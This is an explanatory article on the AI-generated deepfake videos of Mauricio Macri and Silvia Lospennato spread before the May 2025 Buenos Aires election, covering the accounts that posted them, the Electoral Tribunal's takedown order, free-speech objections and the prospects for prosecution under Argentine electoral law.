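# The AI deepfake of Mauricio Macri in the May 2025 Buenos Aires election

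## The election and the fake videos

On the evening of 17 May 2025, hours before Buenos Aires voted for its city legislature, accounts that support President Javier Milei spread a fake video on the social network X. In it, Mauricio Macri, Argentina's president from 2015 to 2019, appears to withdraw his party's lead candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and ask people to vote for her rival Manuel Adorni, Milei's spokesman. The video was a deepfake, meaning audio, an image or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A second deepfake, of Lospennato, and two forged news items also circulated before the vote. Adorni's list came first in the election the next day. The episode led to a court order to X, a referral to prosecutors and proposals for new electoral rules.

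### The contest in the city

Voters were electing 30 of the 60 members of the legislature of the City of Buenos Aires. The city held this vote separately from the national election of October 2025 and suspended the primaries that normally reduce the number of competing lists. Seventeen lists competed, and *Elecciones 2025 en la Ciudad de Buenos Aires* (2026), by IDECBA, the city's statistics institute, links the unusually fragmented ballot to the lack of primaries.

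PRO, the centre-right party that Macri founded, had governed the city since 2007. It ran in the Buenos Aires Primero alliance, with Lospennato, a national deputy, at the top of the list. Adorni led the list of La Libertad Avanza (LLA), Milei's party. Leandro Santoro led Es Ahora Buenos Aires, the list of Peronism, the broad movement that goes back to President Juan Perón. Kirchnerism, the dominant wing of Peronism in recent decades, is named after the former presidents Néstor Kirchner and Cristina Fernández de Kirchner.

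PRO and LLA both appealed to voters who wanted to keep Kirchnerism out of office. In the city's 2023 legislative vote, the coalition that PRO led took 49.7% and LLA about 14%, by IDECBA's figures. Since then, Milei had become president and some of PRO's leaders had moved towards him. Patricia Bullrich, PRO's presidential candidate in 2023, was now his security minister. On election morning, the business daily El Cronista wrote that LLA aimed to complete its advance on PRO, while PRO mainly wanted to prove that it still mattered in its original stronghold. El Cronista's *Adorni en el cierre de campaña* reported that, at Adorni's closing rally, Milei dismissed PRO as "failed yellows" (yellow is the party's colour) who were fighting for fourth place.

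Most polls had Santoro slightly ahead of Adorni, according to El Cronista's *Ganó Adorni*, and all had Lospennato third, according to the same paper's *Qué dicen las dos últimas encuestas* (2025). A PRO voter who feared a Peronist victory therefore already had a tactical reason to consider Adorni. An appeal from Macri to unite behind Adorni would have been surprising but would have made sense.

Argentine law limits when parties may make such appeals. The Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires (2025), or Electoral Tribunal, the court that supervises the city's elections, noted in a ruling on an earlier complaint that the legal campaign period had opened on 19 March, sixty days before the vote. The campaign ends with electoral silence (in Spanish, *veda electoral*), a ban on campaigning just before and during voting. The ban was already in force on Friday 16 May, so a genuine video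 of Macri asking for votes for Adorni on the Saturday would also have breached it.

### Saturday 17 May

Macri later said that the day's false material began in the morning with videos of floods in the city from about fifteen years earlier, according to La Nación's *Patricia Bullrich respaldó a LLA tras el video falso*. A severe storm had just flooded parts of the surrounding suburbs, so old footage could pass for new and damage the party that ran the city. The claim about the flood videos is Macri's own, and they have drawn far less attention than what came later.

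The Macri deepfake appeared late in the afternoon, according to El Cronista, and ran for just over a minute. In it, the fake Macri says he has decided to take Lospennato out of the race to "stop Kirchnerism from winning", as translated in the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls*. He then asks everyone to vote for Adorni, "the one who truly represents the change we need", as quoted in the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025). The latter article described the clip as low quality and the voice as stiff and unnatural. Someone close to Macri told reporters that the production quality alone should have given it away. Macri himself called the video crude, but also a "credible recreation" of himself.

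Macri responded on X at 22:14 that night, according to the time encoded in the post's identification number. He wrote that he had never made the statements, called the video an attempt at electoral fraud and repeated his support for Lospennato. At 22:57, two lawyers for Buenos Aires Primero, Ezequiel Jarvis and Matías Giampaolo, filed a complaint with the Electoral Tribunal, which ordered X to remove the posts before three in the morning.

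The second deepfake came hours after the first, according to El Cronista. In it, Lospennato appears to announce that "together with Mauricio Macri's leadership" she has withdrawn, again to stop Kirchnerism, and asks her supporters to vote for Adorni. La Nación's *Libertarian accounts spread fake news and a fake video of Mauricio Macri* (2025), the fullest press account of the day, gives the wording. Lospennato replied on X that she was still running and that the videos were an electoral crime. She added that the way to beat liars and rule-breakers was "with votes and decency".

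Two forged news items circulated alongside the videos. One imitated an article in La Nación, one of the country's main newspapers, with a headline saying that Macri had cancelled Lospennato's candidacy. The forger copied the paper's layout and added the byline of Matías Moreno, a real journalist at the paper. The other was a fake screenshot from LN+, the newspaper's television channel, showing two of the channel's journalists, Hugo Macchiavelli and Roberto Funes Ugarte, beside an image of the fake Macri and a statement he never made. La Nación said that it had published no such article and that LN+ had broadcast nothing of the sort.

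Each fake item made up for a weakness in another. Macri held no position on the list, so a sceptical voter might have wondered whether he could remove its lead candidate, but the Lospennato video appeared to show her agreeing. Both videos came from partisan accounts, but the forged article and screenshot made it look as if an established news organisation had confirmed the story. La Nación's *Los libertarios rinden un homenaje involuntario al periodismo* argues that the article's forgers needed the credibility of the journalism that Milei's supporters regularly insult. A real withdrawal on the eve of an election would also have produced a leader's announcement, a candidate's statement and press coverage. It is unknown whether one group planned all four items together.

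### Who posted the material

The firmest evidence comes from the Electoral Tribunal's ruling on the complaint, *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025), which states that Tribunal officials certified that the Macri video appeared on nine X accounts: @gordoedicion, @GordoDan_, @TalibanMilei, @LaFuerzadeMilei, @TTendenciaX, @ElTrumpista, @TheRealBuni, @ElPittttt and @TommyShelby_30. The ruling does not give the order of the posts, separate original posts from reposts or determine who produced the video.

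The best known of the nine is @GordoDan_, the account of Daniel Parisini, a streamer who leads a group of Milei activists called Las Fuerzas del Cielo ("the forces of heaven"). La Nación reported that he reposted the video and that @TommyShelby_30 shared the false LN+ screenshot.

Newspapers named a tenth account, @MileiEmperador, that the Tribunal did not. Many people attribute it to Santiago Caputo, Milei's chief political strategist, but nobody has proved that he runs it. The newspapers differ on what the account did. El Cronista counted it among those that began spreading the Macri video. La Nación instead reported that it reposted the forged article from @PatricioVogel1, which had 18 followers at the time. Almost nobody would have seen the forgery if a larger account had not passed it on. According to the Herald, prosecutors also named @MileiEmperador in a request to X.

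In *From 'Caputito' to 'Fat Dan'* (2025), a Buenos Aires Times column, Agustino Fontevecchia wrote that Franco Buoniconto, an influencer with ties to Caputo who posts as @TheRealBuni, published the video first and that Milei himself reposted it. The account is on the Tribunal's list, which is consistent with the first claim but does not confirm it, and both claims rest on the column.

There are only accusations and denials about who made the video. Macri said that the people who published it belonged to LLA's closest circle. El Cronista called the operation anonymous but saw in it "all the fingerprints" of Caputo's group. The same article says that people around Karina Milei, the president's sister and Caputo's rival for influence, had distanced themselves from the video. It also quotes an official who wondered whether the video's makers wanted to help Adorni or just to confuse the contest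 further. LLA denied involvement. La Voz de San Justo's *Francos, sobre el video falso de Macri* (2025) reported that Guillermo Francos, Milei's chief of cabinet, called this use of AI wrong and said that the authorities had to find those responsible, but also that Macri would have to prove any accusation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1079*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists those behind the videos as unknown actors affiliated with pro-LLA accounts.

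It is also unclear how many people saw the video. La Nación wrote that the false material went out before "millions of people" on social networks, but the phrase was rhetorical rather than a measured figure. Neither La Nación nor the two English-language papers give a view count or mention a reader note, a correction that X users can attach to a misleading post.

### The fact-checks and the 2015 advertisement

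The Argentine fact-checking organization Chequeado and AFP Factual, the news agency AFP's fact-checking team, examined the videos of Macri and Lospennato and found both false. The Tribunal reached its own preliminary finding without forensic analysis. It relied on the facts that Lospennato had not filed to withdraw her candidacy and that Macri had denied the statement from his verified account.

Visual checks can also help. When another fake Macri endorsement appeared that October, Chequeado found the original footage through a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. It also noticed that Macri's teeth changed shape during the clip and found no trace of the message on his or his party's official accounts. Chequeado's *Quinto panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025) warns that detection software and visual clues are both far from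 infallible, and advises readers to look first at where a video comes from. Visual clues are even less telling because some uses of AI are legitimate. During the May campaign, Adorni had openly published an AI-made advertisement in which a woman sings in his support.

Sources disagree about whether the May video reused older footage. The October fact-check in La Nación's *Elecciones legislativas* (2025) traces the October fake to an advertisement from Macri's 2015 presidential campaign. It adds that a fake from before the May city election used the same advertisement. Todo Jujuy (2025) repeats this in nearly the same words, so it is not independent confirmation. Further down, however, the fact-check describes the other version of the clip as a joke from *after* the election, labelled as an AI meme, in which Macri leaves PRO's leadership to return to the football club Boca Juniors. It then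 lists the withdrawal videos of Macri and Lospennato as "two other" fakes. Chequeado's November overview links the advertisement only to the October fake and says simply that AI created the May one. Most likely, the summary at the top of the October fact-check confused the meme with the withdrawal video, but the withdrawal video may also have used the 2015 footage.

### The result and the arithmetic

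The Electoral Tribunal published the final count in *Elecciones año 2025 sobre trámites electorales* (2025). Five lists won seats:

| List | Lead candidate | Votes | Share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Libertad Avanza | Manuel Adorni | 495,966 | 30.7% | 11 |
| Es Ahora Buenos Aires | Leandro Santoro | 450,559 | 27.9% | 10 |
| Buenos Aires Primero (PRO) | Silvia Lospennato | 262,027 | 16.2% | 5 |
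| Volvamos Buenos Aires | Horacio Rodríguez Larreta | 133,108 | 8.2% | 3 |
| Workers' Left Front | Vanina Biasi | 52,031 | 3.2% | 1 |

It was PRO's first defeat in the city in 18 years. The party did not come first in any of the city's 15 districts, as El Cronista's *LLA se impuso en la cuna del PRO* (2025) noted.

Adorni beat Santoro by 45,407 votes. If the video persuaded at least 45,408 of Lospennato's supporters to vote for Adorni, Santoro would have finished first without it, assuming those votes had gone to Lospennato instead. That threshold is about 9% of Adorni's votes and about 15% of the 307,435 that Lospennato would then have had. For Lospennato to have come first, the video would have had to move 188,533 people, or 38% of Adorni's voters. Lospennato supporters who believed she had withdrawn and stayed home would not have affected the order of the top two.

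Buenos Aires Primero would have needed far fewer votes to gain one more seat. The city allocates seats by the D'Hondt method, which divides each list's votes by one, two, three and so on and awards the seats to the highest results. Another 4,190 votes, whether from Adorni or from people who had not voted, would have given the list a sixth seat at the expense of Volvamos Buenos Aires.

These sums show how large an effect would have been needed, not whether there was one. No poll or study is known to have measured whether the video changed anyone's vote, and the other figures do not show whether it did. Before the vote, El Cronista described a poll in which six points separated first and third place, and the actual gap was more than fourteen. But most polls also had the wrong winner, and Rodríguez Larreta, who had governed the city for PRO until 2023, was drawing votes from the same part of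 the electorate with his own list. The video could even have hurt LLA. Fontevecchia recalled that many of Milei's critics had expected it to turn voters against the party. The city also voted by electronic ballot, so anyone who believed that Lospennato had withdrawn would still have found her list on the screen.

Low turnout is also weak evidence that the fake videos affected the election. IDECBA puts turnout at 62.3% of Argentine citizens on the roll, the lowest in any local election since its series began in 1996. The Wikipedia article *2025 Buenos Aires City elections* gives 53.4% because it also counts foreign residents. The city has registered them automatically since 2021, and only 14.8% of them voted. IDECBA attributes the drop to the election having no primaries, no executive posts at stake and no national vote on the same day. El Cronista pointed to similar apathy in the provincial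 elections a week earlier, where no Macri video was circulating.

By October LLA and PRO were allies, and Macri was asking people in the city to vote for their joint list, which won 47.5% of the city's vote for national deputies.

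## The Electoral Tribunal's order to X and the free speech objection

The Electoral Tribunal took just under four hours to decide on PRO's complaint. The party's lawyers filed it at 22:57 on Saturday 17 May, and three judges signed the ruling electronically between 02:43 and 02:49 on Sunday. They gave X two hours from receiving the order to delete the posts, with no extension, and made PRO's lawyers responsible for drafting and delivering the formal letter to the company. The letter had to reach X by 06:00 for the deadline to expire before polling stations opened at 08:00.

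Roberto Requejo, the city's electoral judge, presides over the Tribunal. The other two members also run ordinary courts, according to the Consejo de la Magistratura's directory of the city's judiciary, the *Guía Judicial* (2024). Romina Tesone's court handles administrative, tax and consumer cases, and Rodolfo Ariza Clerici's handles criminal cases.

### How the judges reasoned

The judges considered Macri's denial and the lack of any resignation in their records enough to establish the preliminary certainty required for an urgent order. They were more cautious about the technology, writing only that the video had apparently been made with AI.

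The tribunal ordered X to delete the posts because they contained false statements about Lospennato giving up her candidacy. The same reasoning would have covered a typed message or an actor imitating Macri's voice. The case was unusually easy because an electoral court can check in its own files whether someone is still a candidate, and few campaign claims can be checked that way. If a deepfake had shown Macri confessing to a bribe, the judges would have had little evidence beyond his denial.

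The judges based their power to act on article 25, paragraph 6, of Law 6031, the city's electoral code, which makes the Tribunal responsible for supervising the proper conduct of elections. They inferred from this duty that they could take whatever measures the integrity of the election required, but cited no provision that mentions deleting online posts. They noted that PRO's list and Lospennato's candidacy both still stood, so a false claim to the contrary could mislead voters and affect their free and informed choice. They did not find that the video had changed any votes or that the people who posted it had meant to deceive.

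The order covered only the posts that PRO had identified, not later copies, other platforms or messaging apps. The judges discussed only the Macri video and did not mention the Lospennato deepfake or the forged news items. They did not suspend any accounts or set a fine in case X missed the deadline.

### What PRO asked for and what it got

PRO had asked for much more than removal:

| PRO's request | The Tribunal's response |
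|---|---|
| Immediate removal of the video | Ordered X to delete the posts PRO had identified |
| Involvement of prosecutors | Sent them a copy of the file |
| Letters to platforms to identify those responsible and preserve usernames, IP addresses and posting dates | No order |
| Proceedings for breaching electoral silence | Opened none |
| An order that LLA must not endorse or benefit from the video | No order |
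| A public statement that no list had withdrawn | Confirmed the candidacy, published the ruling online and left further publicity to the city's election management institute |

The Tribunal did not order X to preserve user data, an omission that may have mattered most for finding out who was behind the video. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and investigators can use it to ask a provider for the customer's name. Tribunal officials had certified that the posts existed, but that did not establish who ran the accounts. Some later reports wrongly say that X was ordered to preserve user data, probably because of a separate request from prosecutors. The Buenos Aires Herald reported on election day that the General Prosecutors' Office had written to X in San Francisco, asking it to delete the video and keep IP addresses and other information that might help a future court case.

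The judges explained that they did not investigate the matter themselves because the city's constitution provides for an accusatory system, in which judges resolve only disputes that others bring to them and criminal complaints go to prosecutors. The Tribunal therefore sent the file to the city's prosecutors to decide what course it should take, "if any". The accusatory system probably also explains why the Tribunal opened no proceedings over electoral silence. PRO had alleged a crime under Article 140 of the National Electoral Code, which punishes people who use deceit to influence a vote, but the judges took no position on whether anyone had committed it.

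They also drew the prosecutors' attention to an agreement registered on 25 March 2025, which had settled the prosecutors' lawsuit against the city government. In it, the government promised concrete measures to prevent the use of people's biometric data, such as their faces and voices, in AI systems without their consent. The agreement gives special attention to minors, people at risk and public employees. The Tribunal was responding to a complaint from PRO, but it wanted the prosecutors to hold PRO's own city administration to that promise. This could not help much on election night, because the agreement bound the city government and not X or the people who posted the video.

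### Whether X complied

No public record shows when PRO's lawyers delivered the order, or whether and when X deleted the posts, so it is unknown whether the ruling prevented any voters from seeing the video.

Even prompt compliance would have come late, because the video had already circulated for some eight or nine hours when the judges signed the order. More of that time passed before PRO complained than between the complaint and the order.

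Estimates of the video's views differ enormously. Jorge José Lawand's *Inteligencia artificial y propaganda electoral digital* (2026), a comparison of Argentine and Brazilian law, puts the number at 500,000 by the time of the ruling. El Cronista reported that Julio Cobos, a national deputy who proposed a law against such videos, put it at more than 14 million. The figures may cover different periods or different sets of posts. Neither measures how many people in the city saw the video before voting, since one person can account for several views and many X users live elsewhere. Lawand also wrongly describes the decision as taking days.

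### How the government and PRO responded

Milei's supporters were invoking free speech before the Tribunal ruled. On Saturday, María Eugenia Vidal, PRO's campaign manager, accused @GordoDan_ and @MileiEmperador of lying about Macri's support for Adorni. La Nación reported that minutes later @MileiEmperador, the account attributed to Caputo, posted, "It seems they don't like freedom of expression that much." By then, according to El Cronista, the accounts that had spread the video were treating it as a joke.

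Milei voted shortly after 11:00 on Sunday. When reporters asked about PRO's complaint, he called Macri a crybaby who was "pure glass", meaning too easily hurt, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Milei, tras la denuncia de fake news* (2025). In his Buenos Aires Times column of 31 May, Agustino Fontevecchia reported that Milei later appealed to freedom of expression and said that "it was clear it was a joke". Milei also suggested that Macri was too old to understand some forms of online culture, and defended anonymity on the grounds that important authors had published influential works under pseudonyms.

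Adorni, who stood to gain from the video, told reporters that it would be preferable for such things not to happen, but that fake and AI-made videos were common and some had targeted him, the Herald reported. He found it regrettable that PRO blamed another party for promoting this one.

After voting at 14:00, the security minister, Patricia Bullrich, said, "It doesn't matter who spreads it, what matters is that it isn't official," according to La Nación. She accused Macri of using the affair to distract from what she considered the real choice, between Milei's programme and a return of Kirchnerism. She also pointed to an aggressive video PRO itself had released on the Thursday, which she said portrayed Milei as corrupt and a traitor.

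Guillermo Francos, the chief of cabinet, broke with Milei by condemning the video, though he left it to Macri to prove in court who was behind it. With the October national election in mind, he also said there were "much more important political interests than a fight over the video", La Voz de San Justo reported.

PRO's leaders had answered the "joke" defence that morning at a press conference in the Café Tortoni. Macri called the operation the most "vile and perverse" he had seen in politics and said it broke all the rules of the game. Lospennato called it an attack on democracy as a whole, not only on her party. La Nación reported that Macri also said the operation had failed "because the truth is much more powerful". It was natural for a party leader to say this while people were voting, but it is also the classic argument for answering lies instead of deleting them.

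### Could the video deceive anyone?

Milei's claim that the video was clearly a joke has some support. The production was poor, and Fontevecchia agreed that a keen observer could have noticed. But a crude fake can still deceive people who see it briefly on a phone. A follower of Daniel Parisini's account might have recognised a prank, while a PRO voter who received the clip from a relative lacked that context.

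The video also lacked the usual signs of satire. The fake Macri made a plausible tactical appeal and said nothing absurd or exaggerated. The forged article is even harder to explain as humour, because its imitation of La Nación served to make the story believable. Different people may have produced the video and the article, so the article is not conclusive evidence of what the video's maker intended, but it does show that at least one person was trying to get voters to believe the story.

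The Tribunal's ruling of 18 May does not mention satire. Lawand credits the Tribunal with a test under which the law protects satire if an average viewer could reasonably recognise it as such. That would be a sensible test, but it does not appear in the ruling.

Bullrich's argument has a different weakness. Whether LLA officially released the video matters in deciding whether to blame the party, but not to a voter who thinks Macri is speaking. Her point would be stronger as advice to check official accounts. In 2018 the National Electoral Chamber, the federal appeals court for electoral matters, created a register of the official accounts of candidates, parties and party leaders so that voters could do this. But Macri did not deny the video until hours after it appeared, and a voter who checked his account before then would have found no explanation.

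Her comparison with PRO's Thursday video does not excuse the deepfake either. Calling a president corrupt may be unfair or even defamatory, but viewers of an attack advertisement know that an opponent is making the accusation. The deepfake made an opponent's message appear to come from Macri himself.

### Did the order restrict opinion?

Whether Lospennato was a candidate was a matter of fact. After the order, anyone could still argue that she ought to withdraw, that a vote for her helped Kirchnerism or that Macri was finished. According to El Cronista, an account close to Caputo had reacted to the row by writing that PRO's behaviour left no choice but to vote for Adorni. The Tribunal's order did not restrict such a post, though electoral silence may have.

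Lawand defends bans on electoral deepfakes on the similar ground that they forbid fabricated statements meant to deceive, not criticism or satire. He applies the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' test from *Herrera Ulloa v. Costa Rica* (2004), under which a restriction on speech must have a basis in law, pursue a compelling aim that the American Convention on Human Rights allows, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. In *Kimel v. Argentina* (2008), the court added that restrictions on political speech must be read especially narrowly.

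The Tribunal's order meets the second requirement, since protecting voters from a false claim that a candidate had withdrawn is plainly a legitimate aim. There is also a good case that it meets the third, because it covered only specific posts and there was little time before the polls opened for a correction to reach people who had seen the video. A label saying that the video was fake would have been a milder remedy, but the judges did not discuss one.

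The legal basis is the weakest part of the order. Lawand notes that the Inter-American Court expects laws to define restrictions precisely, and he criticises Argentina for relying on the broad wording of Article 140. The provision the Tribunal used is even broader. It gives the judges a duty to supervise the election and does not define any forbidden content. The Convention also generally rules out censorship before publication and relies on penalties afterwards. Deleting a post that is already online does not fit clearly into either category, because it punishes nobody but stops others from seeing the post.

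The Tribunal's power to remove posts could grow, which is a more serious objection than any that Milei or Bullrich raised. Candidates often exaggerate, quote each other out of context and make promises they cannot keep. If a court may delete whatever might mislead voters, it can end up deciding what the campaign is about, and judges may have ties to the politicians who benefit. The Tribunal's general remarks about error and informed voting could support that kind of intervention. This order was limited because it rested on a specific claim about a candidacy, which the Tribunal's own records contradicted.

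The federal prosecutor Ramiro Gonzalez (2025) saw the same difficulty in *Gil Dominguez, Andres c/ Poder Ejecutivo Nacional*, an opinion on a later request for national measures against deepfakes. He wrote that only a thin line separates lawful from unlawful campaigning, and that simply treating parties' digital strategies as prohibited acts would deny political conversation in public. But he rejected the idea that the internet should be beyond judges' authority, and he had no doubt that deepfakes endanger elections.

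### Was anyone heard first?

The ruling gives no sign that the Tribunal heard X, the holders of the nine accounts or LLA before it decided. In April, by contrast, when a complaint accused PRO's candidates of improper posts on Instagram, the Tribunal let Buenos Aires Primero answer before it ruled. Its lawyer, Matías Giampaolo, argued that the candidates had posted from their personal accounts without using public resources, and asked the judges to reject the complaint. A month later, he co-signed the complaint about the Macri video.

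The difference is easy to justify because in April the vote was weeks away, while on the night of 17 May even a short exchange of documents could have lasted until the polls opened. Several of the accounts also used pseudonyms, so the Tribunal might not have known whom to notify. The risk of a mistake was small too, since the account holders could hardly have shown that Lospennato had resigned.

The judges planned no hearing for after the video's removal. They notified PRO's lawyers, the city government, the prosecutors and the election management institute, and made PRO's lawyers responsible for notifying X. They did not order anyone to notify the account holders or invite them to respond once the election was over. Lawand, drawing on work by the legal scholar Piedra, lists transparent procedures and the possibility of judicial review among the safeguards that any system for removing false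 content needs. Here a court made the decision and published its reasons, which is more than users can expect when a platform deletes a post on its own. But a later hearing would not have delayed the urgent removal, and it would have given the account holders a chance to argue before a judge that the video was a joke.

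## Whether spreading the video was a crime

PRO's lawyers had cited Article 140 of the National Electoral Code in their complaint. It sets a prison sentence of two months to two years for anyone who uses deceit to induce another person to vote a certain way or abstain. The article is one sentence long and doesn't mention AI or social networks, so whether it covers spreading the video depends largely on how judges interpret it.

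The National Electoral Chamber interpreted the law in *Villaver, M. V. s/infracción ley 19.945* (2025) on 15 July 2025, two months after the city election. The case concerned fake campaign advertisements from 2021, and the judges took their definitions from earlier rulings and commentaries on criminal law.

### What Article 140 requires

Deceit means making someone believe that something false is true. A lie counts as deceit only if it could mislead someone. According to one commentary that the judges quoted, the deceit must keep the victim from discovering the truth, given that person's circumstances and those of the case. Another compares the offence to fraud, in which victims act voluntarily but only because someone has tricked them.

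The act must also be intended to influence how people vote. The judges cited a 2007 appeals ruling that requires a concrete action to win votes for a particular candidate or to stop people voting for another. Lying about a politician without that aim may be a different offence, but it does not fall under Article 140.

The crime requires direct intent, so prosecutors have to show that the person wanted to influence votes by deceiving voters. Sharing a false video carelessly, or while realising that it might mislead a few people, is not enough.

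They do not have to show that any vote changed, because the offence is complete once someone begins trying to induce voters. Nobody has measured the Macri video's effect, and Macri himself said the operation had failed, but neither fact makes a legal difference.

### The fake interview with Mario Negri

Mario Negri, a national deputy, was competing in the 2021 primaries to run for senator for Córdoba province when two Facebook advertisements used a fake interview to attack him. In it, he appears to talk to journalists about a WhatsApp screenshot that supposedly showed him asking his employees for part of their salaries to fund his campaign. According to the prosecutor, someone had taken the journalists' voices from an interview with a different deputy and added Negri's voice from an older interview. This was ordinary splicing, and the charge did not depend on the use of AI.

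Facebook displayed one advertisement between 400,000 and 450,000 times, for 85,730.84 pesos, and the other between 350,000 and 400,000 times, for 90,671.62 pesos. The figures come from the public library of political advertisements kept by Meta, Facebook's owner. The display counts include every appearance on a screen.

Because someone had paid for the advertisements, Facebook held records that led to a suspect. The company gave investigators the name, phone number and email address of the person who had created the payment account, along with the IP addresses of its logins. The woman named in those records admitted creating the advertising account and said it was linked to Primero Córdoba, the page that ran the videos. According to the prosecutor, the upload came from her home internet connection, which was in her mother's name.

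Her lawyers answered that she had only opened the account. She worked for a media agency that set up Facebook advertising accounts for clients. The lawyers said that one client had asked for this account, and that from then on only people the client chose could add or edit content. They also argued that the advertisements could not have influenced voters.

A federal judge in Córdoba had indicted her and frozen 150,000 pesos of her assets, less than the advertisements had cost. The Chamber upheld the indictment because her explanation did not, for the time being, outweigh the evidence. That was reasonable at this stage, since opening accounts for clients would explain why her name was on this account but not why the upload came from her home.

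The judges dealt more quickly with the argument about influence and cited the number of impressions to reject it. That number shows that the advertisements reached many screens, but not that the fake could fool anyone. *Villaver* therefore gives little guidance on how convincing a fake has to be.

The judges also thought that other people might be responsible. Negri's lawyers argued that several people had each contributed to the operation, and the Chamber ordered further investigation of unexplored leads.

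Judge Alberto Dalla Via agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion. Much of it repeats his colleagues' text word for word, though he left out their acknowledgement that the accused had offered an alternative account of events. His main addition was to separate any harm to Negri's honour, which he left to ordinary criminal law, from harm to his candidacy, which he thought electoral law must protect because voters cannot choose without candidates. He applied the same reasoning to people still competing in a primary.

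Dalla Via also criticised anonymity more harshly, comparing people who make anonymous accusations online to the hidden informers whose word was enough for the Inquisition to burn someone. But he did not make anonymity part of the offence, and he too wanted the investigation to continue.

The judges wrote that the indictment was not a final decision about the woman's guilt. In *Fiori*, a 2024 ruling, the same court had explained that an indictment requires only probability, while a conviction requires certainty. The Ministerio Público de la Defensa, the national public defenders' office, includes both rulings in a bulletin on electoral crime that runs to December 2025, but the bulletin mentions no later step in *Villaver*. As of December 2026, no trial or verdict has come to light.

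### Whether the Macri video fits

News reports collected by the aggregator Ground News in July 2025 called *Villaver* a precedent for the Macri and Lospennato videos. In one respect, the Macri video fits Article 140 better than the Negri advertisements did. The fake interview only accused Negri, so prosecutors had to infer that it was meant to cost him votes, whereas the fake Macri explicitly asks people to vote for Adorni. Dalla Via's argument about candidacies also applies more strongly, because the Macri video told voters that a candidate had left the race, while the Negri advertisements discredited a candidate.

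The video's poor quality matters legally because the deceit must be capable of misleading. A defence lawyer would point to the stiff voice that the Buenos Aires Times described and argue that viewers could have discovered the truth. But if judges took the requirement to mean that viewers could not have discovered the truth, almost no online fake would qualify, because a determined voter can nearly always check. It would make more sense to ask what an ordinary voter would have believed on the night before the vote, with a forged newspaper article seeming to confirm the story. A crude fake could still be illegal under that test, although a conviction would be easier if the fake were plausible.

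The offence does not require payment, which matters mainly as evidence. Few people pay to spread something by accident, so a payment can help show intent, and it also leaves billing details. Investigators looking into unpaid posts on X have to start from account registrations and IP addresses, which the Electoral Tribunal had not ordered the company to preserve.

Using a pseudonym is not a crime under Article 140, so it also affects only proof. Daniel Parisini is publicly associated with @GordoDan_, so investigators would know from the start whom to question about that account. For @MileiEmperador, they would first have to prove who runs it. For either account, they would also need to establish who published the post. The woman in *Villaver* disputed that point even though the account was in her name.

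The difference between making a fake and reposting it matters more legally. The offence under Article 140 is inducing voters by deceit, not producing a video. Someone who made the clip as an experiment and never passed it on would not have induced anyone. Reposting it to a large following could have been an offence even for a person who had no part in making it, but only if they had the necessary intent.

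The Chamber touched on reposts in *Mendoza*, a 2024 ruling about threats made to the family of Sergio Massa in 2023, when he was economy minister and running for president. Two of the judges remarked that retweets, likes and reposts would deserve a different assessment from messages the accused had written.

This would help anyone who had only reposted the Macri video. But the remark was an aside, because the accused in *Mendoza* had apparently written their own messages. Threats are also a poor comparison, because a repost may add little to a threat, while a false story can become more believable each time another account repeats it.

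Intent would probably be the hardest element to prove. Users who thought the video was real, or who shared it as a joke and expected every follower to understand that, did not mean to deceive anyone. The time of a post could help prosecutors, because users who first shared the video after Macri denied it at 22:14 would find it harder to claim they had believed it. To rebut the claim that a post was a joke, prosecutors would need other evidence, such as captions, private messages or signs of coordination with whoever forged the news items.

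The federal prosecutor Ramiro Gonzalez has not said how he would classify the video. In his opinion of 29 September 2025, he wrote that using deepfakes is sometimes a crime in itself, but that the thin line he saw in campaign law also applies to Article 140. On the Chamber's reading, someone who knew the video was false and posted it to win votes for Adorni would violate Article 140, if that article covers city elections. Nobody is known to have proved in court that any of the account holders did this.

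### A national offence in a city election

*Villaver* does not settle whether Article 140 applies to the city's vote, because Negri was seeking a seat in the national Senate, while Lospennato was running for the city legislature under the city's own electoral code.

The article's wording supports applying it to the Buenos Aires election, because it refers to inducing "another" to vote and does not limit the offence to national elections. But the article is part of a code written for national elections, and courts are not allowed to extend a crime by analogy to cases the law does not cover.

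Some judges read electoral offences very literally. In February 2025, a federal judge in Neuquén dismissed a case against a person accused of destroying ballots in 2023, according to the bulletin of the Ministerio Público de la Defensa. Congress had since changed the voting system and reworded the offence to cover ballots at the voting table instead of those in the closed voting room. The prosecutor argued that the two were equivalent, but the judge disagreed and applied the new law in the accused's favour. A defence lawyer in the Macri case could ask for an equally literal reading.

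Which prosecutors should act is also debatable. A 2019 law gave the federal electoral courts jurisdiction over crimes committed in "the processes provided for in the electoral laws", without specifying whether these include local elections. If they do, the case would go to Gonzalez's office. That office handles electoral cases in the capital from the start and appeals to the National Electoral Chamber from the whole country, according to the Dirección General de Políticas de Género's *Perspectiva de género en las sentencias judiciales. Derechos electorales de las mujeres* (2026), a casebook to which the office contributed.

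The Electoral Tribunal sent the complaint to the city's prosecutors instead. In support, it cited a 2022 ruling by the city's highest court on a complaint that also had a federal electoral case number, so the question of where the city system ends and the federal one begins had come up before. No court is known to have decided which system the Macri video falls under.

### The complaint since May 2025

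Little is publicly known about what happened to the complaint after election day. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake of Macri Sparks Legal Action During Electoral Silence* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, collects newspaper headlines of 18 May that mention requests for urgent measures and for searches to identify who made the video. The headlines do not show who would have been searched, and there is no sign that a judge authorised any search. The only investigative step known from press reports is the prosecutors' election-day letter to X. X's reply, if there was one, is not public.

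The government gave prosecutors little encouragement. In the days after the vote, Milei opposed pursuing people over what they post on social networks, according to headlines in Ground News' *Milei Defends the Broadcast of a Fake Video that Harms Macri*. Francos had left it to Macri to prove who was behind the video. But prosecutors must open cases of this kind on their own initiative under the federal rules that the Chamber cited in *Villaver*. Macri could provide evidence, but he does not have to prove who was responsible.

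Gonzalez's September 2025 opinion is the latest known official document to mention the affair. He noted that the lawyer asking for measures against deepfakes had cited the Macri and Lospennato videos alongside the Negri case. He identified the videos only by the number of the Electoral Tribunal's record certifying the posts, and named no suspect or investigating prosecutor. By contrast, he reported that a judge had indicted several people over the threats to Massa's family and that the Chamber had upheld the indictments. This difference suggests that the Macri complaint had not progressed far in its first four months, although the city's prosecutors may have taken steps that he had no reason to mention.

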